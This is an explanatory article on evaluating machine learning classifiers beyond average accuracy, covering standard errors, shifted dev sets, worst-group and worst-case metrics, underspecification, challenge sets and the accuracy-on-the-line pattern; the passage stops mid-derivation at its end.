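# Measuring machine learning models beyond average accuracy: shifted dev sets, subpopulations, worst-case inputs and interventions

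## What average accuracy measures and how it can hide a failure

In machine learning, people fit a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Many models are classifiers, which pick one answer from a fixed list for each input. For example, a classifier might name the animal in a photograph or identify the command spoken in a recording. The right answer for an input is called its label, and it usually comes from a person who looked at the photograph or listened to the recording.

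Developers train a classifier by adjusting it until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples, the training data. A model can do well on these examples by memorising them, so developers measure it on labelled data they kept out of training. They usually divide this held-out data into two parts. They use the dev set (short for development set) to compare versions of a model and choose among them, and they use the test set only after they have chosen. They need a separate test set because picking the best of fifty models by dev set score partly selects for luck, so the chosen model's dev set score will be too high.

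The usual measurement on either set is average accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) sampled 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same source as the training data and 53 used data from a different source, with some using both. Only 26 gave error bars of any kind. The sample covers how researchers evaluate models, not how companies decide whether to release a product, but companies often borrow their methods from research.

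### The definition and its standard error

A distribution, here P, fixes how often each kind of input turns up, and with which label. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, and y for the label. Average accuracy is then a probability under P:

Acc_P(f) = Pr[f(x) = y], for a pair (x, y) drawn at random from P.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has every case that P could produce. Evaluators estimate it from n test cases. If the model gets a share a of them right, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

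SE = √(a(1 − a)/n).

A model that is right on 9,300 of 10,000 cases has an estimated accuracy of 93%, with a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 92.5% to 93.5%. Testing on four times as many cases would halve the interval's width.

The formula works only when the cases are independent and there are enough of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at reading tests with several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage tends to miss all of them, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions would. On one such test, the correct standard error was about three times the one the formula gives. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations and found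 that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the formula gives an error of zero. Bowyer et al. accept the formula for tests with thousands of cases but recommend other intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred.

The percentage is also somewhat ambiguous. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in February 2026, separates accuracy on a test's fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The simple standard error is valid for the wider population but too large for the fixed list. The wider population matters here because P stands for it, but that population depends on which questions count as similar. Even a carefully computed interval covers only the uncertainty about P.

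### Models A and B

Suppose we test two models that recognise spoken commands on 9,000 recordings of speakers with a common accent and 1,000 of speakers with a rare one. Model A is right on 96% of the common-accent recordings and 66% of the rare-accent ones, which makes 8,640 + 660 = 9,300 correct answers, or 93% overall. Model B is right on 92% of both groups, so 92% overall.

A's one-point lead is too large to put down to sampling error. The standard error of the difference is only 0.37 points, even if we treat the two scores as coming from separate test sets. Comparing the models recording by recording, as Miller recommends, usually makes it smaller, because models tend to make errors on the same recordings. Testing on ten times as many recordings would only confirm A's lead.

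If the share of rare cases is r, A's accuracy is 0.96(1 − r) + 0.66r, or 0.96 − 0.30r, while B's stays at 0.92. The two are equal when r = 0.04/0.30, about 13.3%.

| Share of rare cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 92% |
| 10% (the test set) | 93% | 92% |
| 13.3% | 92% | 92% |
| 40% | 84% | 92% |
| 100% | 66% | 92% |

So a modest change in who uses the product, from one speaker in ten having the rare accent to one in seven, reverses the ranking even though neither model has changed. If the product becomes popular in a region where 40% of speakers have the rare accent, A is eight points worse.

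Real evaluations produce the same pattern. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studies tests in which a method reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to name the step where it went wrong. One test set has 163 failures, of which 108 were planted by the test's makers and 55 occurred naturally. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, read each log up to the current step, while a far simpler classifier looked only at the words of one step at a time. Each was right on 82 failures (50.3%). The classifier was more accurate on the planted errors (65.7% to 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 was more accurate on the natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%). They were both right on only 36 failures.

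The top of the same ranking was just as fragile. The best method beat the runner-up by 62.0% to 60.7% in the published test, where planted errors made up 66.3% of the cases. Its lead would disappear if that share fell to 63.0%. Xu and Gao cannot say for certain that planting is what matters, since every failure on a coding task was also planted, but the ranking depends on the composition of the test set either way. Someone who wants to debug agents that fail on their own would do much better with GPT-4.1 than the tie suggests.

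### The argument against relying on the average alone

Average accuracy weights each kind of case by its frequency in the test data. In the invented example, the common accent counts nine times as much as the rare one only because the test data has nine times as many recordings of it. In extreme cases, a model can score well without doing anything useful. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) gives the example of safety evaluations, where one answer is often much more common than the other. If 2% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, a classifier that labels every reply harmless is 98% accurate but misses every harmful reply.

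Those weights can do damage because the world in which people use the model often doesn't match the test data. The frequencies may change, as they did for A and B. The model may also receive inputs that the test data never contained, such as recordings from a new kind of microphone. Or some errors may matter more than others, which Andrew Ng's letter *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* illustrates with web search. People forgive a search engine for a mediocre apple pie recipe, but someone who types "youtube" wants one particular site and will lose trust in an engine that misses it.

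When some errors do more harm than others, the ranking of two models can reverse even if the frequencies of common and rare cases don't change. Suppose model A makes 360 errors on common cases and 340 on rare ones, while model B makes 720 and 80. A makes fewer errors in total. But if an error on a rare case does c times as much harm as one on a common case, A's total harm is 360 + 340c and B's is 720 + 80c, so B is better once c exceeds about 1.4. A misunderstood command in a hospital ward could easily do more than 1.4 times as much harm as one in a living room.

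Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions that someone would have to make to treat accuracy as a measure of fitness for use: only consequences matter; the inputs, predictions and right answers capture everything relevant about the setting; the input can be ignored once the model has made its prediction; benefits and harms reduce to numbers that can be averaged across people; all errors are equally bad; and the test data resemble the data in use. Few evaluators would accept all six if asked, but the paper argues that even careful evaluations tend to drop one assumption and keep the rest.

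The argument also needs the premise that models with equal average accuracy on P can behave differently on data from outside P. Otherwise, average accuracy might still work as a proxy. A model that does better on P might generally do better elsewhere, and then the exact weights in the average would hardly matter.

### Underspecification

The best-known support for that premise is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that all do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The model a developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that fixes details like the model's starting values.

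Their simplest illustration is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average length of an infection D. In the early weeks the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early weeks equally well. But the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak below 5%. Testing the two pairs on other data from the early weeks would not distinguish them.

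In their main experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers of the same standard design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then damaged the same test images in various ways. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the damaged ones.

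All 50 models lost more than 50 points on pixelated images, a failure that is separate from underspecification. The spread between the models is evidence of underspecification, because a developer could not have detected a bad seed from ordinary test scores. A larger model trained on far more data still had this problem. It reached 86.2% on ordinary images with a spread of about 0.1 points, but the spread was 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast. The effect was much weaker on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, where the smaller design's spread was only about twice its spread on comparable ordinary images. Extreme pixelation is an artificial test, and other tests will not always show gaps that large.

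The same researchers found a less artificial case in medicine. They tested ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, again differing only in random starting values, on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions differed more on these images than on the standard test set. There were only 287 of these images, but the small sample could not easily explain the extra variation.

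This is enough to show that models with equal average accuracy can behave differently. How often they do is an empirical question, and in some settings accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data rather well. But we cannot tell from average accuracy on P alone which of two models is better in use. We also need to know how the data in use compares with P.

### The defence of the average

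Average accuracy has lasted because it is easy to measure and precise. It needs only one labelled set and one run of the model, and nobody has to record each speaker's accent or search for inputs that break the model. Every case contributes to a single estimate, so Model A's 93% has a standard error of 0.26 points, compared with 1.5 points for its 66% on the rare cases. Estimates for smaller groups can be much less precise. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026), the lowest accuracy on any class depended on a class with two cases, so one changed answer could move the score by 50 points.

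Average accuracy is also hard to manipulate by choosing groups. Suppose A's developers have to report their lowest score over some set of groups, and they choose to split the recordings into morning and evening. If the rare accent is equally common at both times, each half will score about 93% and the report won't show the weakness. However, whoever assembles the test data still decides how much each group counts toward the average, and such a decision produced the tie between GPT-4.1 and a simple word classifier.

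Average accuracy is the right measure when the test data match the data in use and every error is equally serious. Under those conditions, A will make 700 errors in 10,000 cases and B will make 800, so A is the better choice. Hutchinson and colleagues grant that accuracy on matching data would give good guarantees about an application if developers could find out what its data look like, but they add that this is often very difficult.

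Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, also tested how much average accuracy hides, using 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 language models. They divided each benchmark into subdomains by grouping questions on which a model behaves similarly. They weighted each subdomain by its share of the questions, then reduced that weight more the further the model's accuracy there was from its overall average. Their score, Harmony, measures how evenly the remaining weight is spread across subdomains. When they removed overly similar questions to rebalance the benchmarks, average accuracy changed little on those with high Harmony but often changed by a statistically significant amount on those with low Harmony. PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, was among the unstable benchmarks. The average is therefore a fair summary for some benchmarks and a poor one for others,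 and a developer can't tell which from the average alone.

### Four other measurements and their common form

Each of the alternatives changes the data on which the model has to do well.

- **Accuracy on several dev sets** is the model's accuracy on each of a number of dev sets whose data differ from one another, for instance in the hospital or the year they come from.
- **Worst-group accuracy** is the lowest accuracy among a stated list of subpopulations, which are parts of the data that share attributes such as age or dialect.
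- **Worst-case neighbourhood accuracy** is the share of test inputs for which the model is right on every input in the neighbourhood, meaning every input that counts as near the original.
- **Post-intervention accuracy** is accuracy on the cases as they are, or would be, once someone has made a stated change to the world, the input or the model.

All four fit one formula. Let 𝒬 be a family of test distributions, that is, a set of distributions Q on which one might measure the model. The metric is the lowest accuracy over the family:

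min Acc_Q(f), over all Q in 𝒬.

Average accuracy is the special case in which the family contains only P. For several dev sets, the family contains the distribution behind each set. For subpopulations, it contains P restricted to each group. For neighbourhoods, it contains every distribution that can result from moving each test input within its neighbourhood, so the lowest score occurs when an adversary moves each input to a point where the model fails, whenever there is one. For interventions, it contains the distribution that each intervention would produce. If there is only one intervention, the metric is accuracy after that change. Every version still counts all errors equally, however serious they are, so the problem of unequal stakes remains.

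The choice of family of mixes can decide which model wins. Suppose the developers of the command recogniser are confident that rare accents will make up between 5% and 12% of use. A's lowest accuracy over that range is 92.4%, at 12%, and A still beats B. If the range extends to 20%, A's lowest accuracy falls to 90% and B wins. If every mix is possible, the lowest accuracy occurs at one of the pure groups, because the accuracy of a mix is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts. A's lowest accuracy is then 66% and B's is 92%. Developers who choose too narrow a family will miss the failure, but too wide a family can lead them to reject a model because of conditions it will never meet.

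An evaluator who measures models on more than one distribution doesn't have to take the minimum. They can report every score instead, which here means 96% and 66% for A, and 92% and 92% for B. The full list shows that A is better for most speakers, which is lost in the minimum. A third model that was right on 66% of *both* groups would have the same minimum as A, though it is plainly worse. But a full list often gives no ranking, since A leads on one group and B on the other, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that a long list of subdomain scores is awkward to compare across models. The minimum does give a ranking, but the choice to count only the worst distribution in the family is a judgement about what matters, not a result of the measurement.

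## Accuracy on several dev sets with different data

The most direct way to find out how a model does on unfamiliar data is to collect several kinds of data and measure the model on each. If the dev sets come from distributions Q₁ to Qₖ, the metric is a list of k accuracies:

(Acc_Q₁(f), Acc_Q₂(f), …, Acc_Qₖ(f)).

Each entry is an ordinary average accuracy with its own standard error. Usually one dev set resembles the training data and the others differ from it in a known way, such as the hospital, the year or the image quality.

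The test set should preferably come from a different source than the training and dev sets. Suppose developers pick the model that does best on patients from a second hospital, then test it on more patients from the same hospital. The result will be a fair estimate of the model's accuracy at that hospital but may overestimate it at a third.

### How the data can shift

We can factor a distribution over inputs x and labels y in two ways:

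P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

In an input shift, also known as covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. A wildlife camera in a new forest takes pictures with different light and vegetation, but a picture of a leopard still has the label "leopard". In a label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. For example, a higher proportion of a clinic's patients might be sick, with the same symptoms as before. In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the correct label for the same input can change. If doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, a patient with a reading of 135 is now diagnosed with it, even though their body hasn't changed.

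Even a pure label shift can change accuracy. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, it is right on 85% of them. If only 10% are sick, it is right on 81%, and the share of its positive results that are correct falls from 82% to 33%. So P(y | x) changes too, as it usually does under label shift when the input doesn't fully determine the label.

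Most real shifts combine more than one type. A new forest, for example, has different animals as well as different lighting. The distinction still matters because it affects what developers can detect. They can notice new lighting from the photographs alone, but a pure concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so they need new labels to detect it.

### Repeating the original collection

The mildest shift arises when researchers try to reproduce the original data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt ImageNet's test data by following the original procedure. ImageNet's makers had taken candidate photographs from the website Flickr and paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. Recht and colleagues did the same with photographs from about the same period, showed each to at least ten workers,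 and produced 10,000 new images, ten for each of 1,000 classes.

They then ran more than 60 existing models on both sets. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than sampling error could explain. The best model on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and researchers have since looked for the same pattern in many other datasets.

The size of the drop depended heavily on how the researchers filtered the photographs. They made three versions of the new set, all with correct labels, using the share of workers who had selected each image. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the old level when they matched this share to the original images, 3.2 points below when they took any image that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points above when they took the most frequently selected images.

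Even the matched version was harder than the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable an image is. The new candidates came from a pool with many poor images, while the old ones had already passed a filter. So a new candidate selected by seven workers out of ten was more likely than an old image with the same count to be a poor image that had scored well by chance. Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers. On average, 85.2% of them selected an old image and 80.7% a new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

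Most of the drop therefore came from harder photographs. It still shows a weakness in the models, because four in five workers could recognise these photographs.

### New sites and new years

Developers can instead take data from places or times that the training data did not cover. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets to study such shifts, with data from different hospitals, cameras, countries, years and users. One task is to detect tumours in microscope images of lymph node tissue. Models with standard training correctly classified 93.2% of images from hospitals in the training data, but only 70.3% of images from a new hospital.

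A gap like that may arise because the models are unused to the new hospital's slides or because the slides are harder for any model. To separate the two, evaluators can train a second model partly on data from the new source and compare both models on the same test cases. Koh and colleagues did this with models that find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. A model whose training included some fields from the test countries scored 63.3%, and one trained without them scored 49.6%, so about 14 points came from unfamiliarity.

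The same check gave the opposite result on a dataset of pedestrian stops by the New York police, where the task was to predict whether the person stopped had a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, and training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help. Koh and colleagues suspect that the data for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and more training data from the same groups would not fix that noise.

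We can't use WILDS to estimate how often a new site or year lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets where the shift caused a large drop. They left out several realistic shifts that had little effect on performance, including some between product categories and between years in online reviews.

### Synthetic corruption

Corrupting images that are already labelled gives shifted data without new labelling, since a blurred photograph of a frog can keep its label. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C this way. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, motion blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity, which gives 75 shifted sets from one set of labels. One of the 15 is pixelation, on which D'Amour and colleagues' otherwise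 equal models differed.

To stop the most destructive corruptions from dominating the total, Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each model with AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. If E(f, c, s) is model f's error rate on corruption c at severity s, then its corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s).

The final score is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better. On clean images, ResNet-50 had a lower error rate than DenseNet-121, 23.9% against 25.6%. On corrupted images, DenseNet-121 did better, scoring 73.4% against 76.7% for ResNet-50.

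They also measured how much each model's error rate rose from clean to damaged images, again relative to AlexNet. By this measure ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet, even though it was far more accurate on both kinds of images. This suggests that its improvement on damaged images came mostly from being more accurate in general. The rise in error helps explain a model's improvement, but it is a bad way to choose a model, because a classifier that is right half the time on both clean and damaged images has no rise at all.

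The main concern about synthetic corruption is that it may not resemble the data a model will encounter in use. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models can withstand image corruption and still fail on a dataset collected differently. A developer worried about rain on a camera lens can easily test for it with synthetic corruption, but a good score on ImageNet-C is weak evidence that a model will work on data from a new hospital.

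### Challenge sets

Evaluators who suspect that a model relies on a shortcut, or spurious cue, can write a dev set where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A well-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. This shortcut often gives the right answer, but it fails on pairs like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

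Their challenge set, HANS, tests for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. It includes some pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and others where it gives the wrong one. A model that always follows the shortcut gets all of the first kind right and all of the second kind wrong. Its average over equal numbers of both would be 50%, the same as for guessing, but scoring the two kinds separately reveals the shortcut. Models of the time, including BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did very poorly on HANS.

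In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT for the task 100 times. All the runs began from the same language model and used the same examples, but differed in the order of the examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top. On dev data from the same source as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

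On HANS pairs with the same words but a different meaning, the 100 models scored from 5% to 55%. On pairs that simply swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored from 0% to 66%. The models were fairly consistent on the rest of HANS, so the variation was concentrated where the shortcut fails. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups of these models, one that used grammar with some success and one that treated sentences roughly as unordered bags of words.

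This is a stronger example of underspecification than the pixelated photographs, because the sentences are short, clear and easy for people. But even the best of the 100 models were only somewhat better than guessing on the swapped pairs, so selecting among them would not have given a good model. HANS also tests only for shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

### Combining the scores

Since a list of accuracies often gives no ranking, developers need a rule for combining the scores. Here are three invented speech recognisers, C, D and E, on four dev sets recorded in different places:

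| | Quiet room | Kitchen | Car | Street | Mean | Minimum | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 85% | 82% | 70% | **81.75%** | 70% | 2.0 |
| Model D | 81% | 79% | 78% | 76% | 78.5% | **76%** | 2.5 |
| Model E | 91% | 87% | 83% | 60% | 80.25% | 60% | **1.5** |

C has the best mean, D has the best minimum, and E has the best average rank, since it comes first on three of the four sets.

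The plain mean is the right choice only if people will use the product equally often in all four places. If the developers added a dev set from a second quiet room, it would count as much as the one from the street.

The minimum accuracy depends only on the set with the lowest score. That makes sense if failure on any set is unacceptable, but a set may score low because even people can't understand its recordings. The lowest of several noisy estimates also tends to be below the true minimum, especially when the sets are small.

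Average rank avoids comparing percentages from sets of unequal difficulty, but it counts E's one-point lead in the car as much as C's ten-point lead over E in the street. It also depends on which other models are included. If somebody adds three poor models that score 65% on every set, E falls to sixth place in the street, its average rank worsens to 2.25, and C becomes the winner with 2.0, even though neither C nor E has changed.

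Another compromise is to divide a model's errors by a baseline's, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do. If AlexNet is wrong on 80% of foggy images and 50% of bright ones, making five fewer errors per hundred images improves the fog score by about 6 points and the brightness score by 10. The easier corruption gets more weight, which a developer may not want. It usually seems best to publish all the scores and to choose a rule for summarizing them before looking at them.

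### How the dev set decides which model wins

Many training methods are meant to help models cope with new sources of data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image collections with several sources each, and compared nine methods on it. Each run holds one source back for testing and trains on the others. The paper tried three rules for choosing among the resulting models. One common rule, which *PGrad* (2023) also follows, uses a dev set made up of 20% of the data from each *training* source. With careful implementation, ordinary training did as well as the best of the other methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing the model.

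Results differ on whether a shifted dev set is better when the test set will be shifted. According to Koh and colleagues, the DomainBed experiments gave higher accuracy on the unseen source when the dev set came from familiar sources. In WILDS, they found that shifted dev sets did equally well or better. They suggest that the reason may be the number and variety of sources. DomainBed has a few very different sources, such as cartoons and photographs, while WILDS often has many similar ones. Accuracy on one group of wildlife cameras predicts accuracy on another group fairly well, but accuracy on cartoons may be a poor predictor of accuracy on sketches. If that is right, a shifted dev set helps only when its shift resembles the test set's shift.

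A dev set from the same source as the training data can also be too easy to show which model is better. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) on images of white blood cells. They trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder with images from one source. On other images from that source, every encoder had a macro-F1 between 0.98 and 0.997. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives each cell type equal weight. On images from a different scanner, the scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.70, and the encoder that had narrowly ranked first came tenth. In eight of 12 pairings of training and test sources, the encoder that scored best on images from the training source did not score best on images from the test source.

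*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) tested whether shifted sets favour models that rely less on shortcuts. The models answered questions by picking out words from a passage, and all had trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing words close to where the question's words appear in the passage, the researchers divided SQuAD's dev questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much a model's accuracy dropped on the second kind. They then compared the models' ranking by reliance on shortcuts with their ranking by accuracy on each of five other question sets.

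They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.81 for the TriviaQA set but only 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, so the two rankings agreed on about 91% of pairs of models in the first case and 55% in the second, barely better than chance. For ordinary SQuAD accuracy, τ was 0.70, higher than for two of the five shifted sets. That comparison may favor SQuAD somewhat, because the shortcut measurements also used SQuAD questions. Still, a developer who used NaturalQuestions or another set, NewsQA, to pick the most robust model could have chosen one that depended on shortcuts 23% more.

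### Cost, shared blind spots and repeated use

Each additional dev set needs its own labels. To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, developers need roughly 3,500 labeled cases. Five sets would need over 17,000, and for medical images a specialist may have to label every one. Privacy law can also prevent hospitals from sharing the images.

Adding more dev sets doesn't help much if they all have the same weakness. Štefánik and colleagues trained a new model on each of their question sets and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. Where the shortcuts didn't work, accuracy fell by about 3% for the model trained on SQuAD itself, but by 15% for the one trained on TriviaQA and 16% for the one trained on SearchQA. Those two sets apparently contain the same shortcuts, so a model could use the shortcuts to score well on them even if it hadn't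 seen such data before. Surprisingly, TriviaQA also ranked models by their reliance on shortcuts better than the other sets did, and the researchers have no firm explanation. They could test only for known shortcuts.

Synthetic sets have gaps too. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects. A model could do well on all 75 versions and still fail when a tree hides part of a car. Reworded questions fill a similar gap for language models.

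The risk of selecting models for luck, a form of overfitting, grows when developers reuse the same dev sets, but the evidence on large benchmarks is fairly reassuring. Researchers had tuned models on ImageNet's images for years before Recht and colleagues collected new ones. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones, whereas later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old if much of the progress had been overfitting. This doesn't rule out overfitting that cost every model the same amount of accuracy on the new images.

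John Miller's doctoral thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), reports a similar experiment with new SQuAD questions and also finds no sign of overfitting. Miller's explanation is that the models make very similar predictions, so testing a hundred of them is less likely to produce a high score by chance than testing a hundred independent ones. A shifted dev set with a few hundred cases is probably easier to overfit, particularly if developers select models by their lowest score across several such sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions for development, so that developers don't have to tune models on the 15 used for testing.

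### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled data from a new site are often plentiful, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the model's behaviour. One method uses its confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Suppose a model is right on 90% of familiar cases. We find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If 75% of the new cases exceed 0.7, we estimate 75% accuracy at the new site. Another method estimates accuracy from how often different models agree.

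*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, between a method's ranking of the models and their ranking by true accuracy. On artificially damaged versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the confidence method reached 0.95 and the agreement method 0.99. On the tumour images from WILDS, the confidence method fell to 0.30 and the agreement method to −0.64, which means the agreement method tended to rank worse models higher.

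The methods did worst when the test cases came from a group that contradicts a spurious cue. For example, most blond people in one set of training photographs are women. Models learn to associate the two, then confidently label blond men as not blond. None of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on that group. When Yu and colleagues tried five of the methods on groups without a strong spurious cue, the average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when a model has learned the wrong association. Even with a perfect rank correlation, we would not know how accurate the best model is.

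Changed label frequencies cause similar trouble. Sharma and Tapadiva tried to choose among their 15 blood-cell encoders without labels, by measuring how evenly each one's predictions were spread over the cell types. This worked almost as well as choosing with labels when the new images contained equal numbers of each type. But real blood contains far more of some types than others, especially neutrophils. With such skewed frequencies, the method picked encoders that scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best available, probably because evenly spread predictions are a good sign only if the cells are evenly spread too. Sharma and Tapadiva found no label-free way of choosing that they considered reliable.

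Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tried to predict how much accuracy a model would lose on damaged CIFAR-10 images. They used no shifted data, labelled or not, only properties of the trained model, such as how quickly its training error rises when its parameters change slightly. Some of these measures were useful, but which ones depended on the type of model and damage. The loss they predicted was the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the damaged images, which can be small because a model is poor at both.

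These methods cannot work for every shift. If doctors change the definition of a disease but the patients stay the same, the model's inputs, answers and confidence also stay the same. An accuracy estimate based only on these will not change, even though the model's true accuracy may have fallen substantially.

Labelling a small random sample is often the better option. With 200 labelled cases, developers can estimate an accuracy of 80% to within about 5.5 points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. That is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy like the one on the new blood scanner. However, a cell type that makes up 2% of the cells will appear only about four times in the sample.

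## Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

Labelling several dev sets is expensive and may be unnecessary. Developers mostly use a dev set to choose between models, not to forecast their exact accuracy. If the model that does best on familiar data also does best on new data, one dev set is enough for that choice, even if every model does worse on the new data. On Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet set, every model did worse but the ranking hardly changed.

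### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how far this pattern extends. They trained models on one dataset, measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the same source and on data from a different source, and plotted one against the other. They used more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. The new data included rebuilt test sets, images with artificial fog, satellite photographs from later years and pictures from new wildlife cameras.

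On many of these shifts the models lay close to a straight line, once the researchers had put both accuracies through the probit transform. This is Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function Φ of the standard normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary scale would eventually run off the end. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which leaves room for a line of the form

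Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b.

Suppose a = 1 and b = −0.5. A model with 80% accuracy on familiar data then gets 63.4% on new data, one with 90% gets 78.3%, and one with 99% gets 96.6%. The drop shrinks from about 17 points to about 2, but the models stay in the same order, as they do for any positive a.

Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in transformed accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 and 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet. It was 0.984 on the satellite photographs, where the score was a model's accuracy in the world region where it did worst. The fit was looser on the wildlife cameras, with an R² of 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models that were not. An R² of 0.536 means a correlation of about 0.73, so many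 pairs of models rank in a different order on the new data than on the familiar data.

They also reported three exceptions. On the tumour images from WILDS, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. The linear fit was also poor for CIFAR-10 images with random noise (R² = 0.44) and for a version of the wildlife data with a different split between training and test images.

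So one dev set is enough for only some shifts. To find out which, developers have to measure several models on labelled data from the new source, even though the line was meant to make that data unnecessary.

### Why there is sometimes a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of when to expect a line. The inputs from two equally common classes form round clouds with spread σ, centred on μ and −μ in d dimensions. A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of the sum of the features weighted by θ. If θ has length 1, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its probit accuracy is θ·μ/σ.

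Now suppose the data shift. The centre μ moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. The new probit accuracy is

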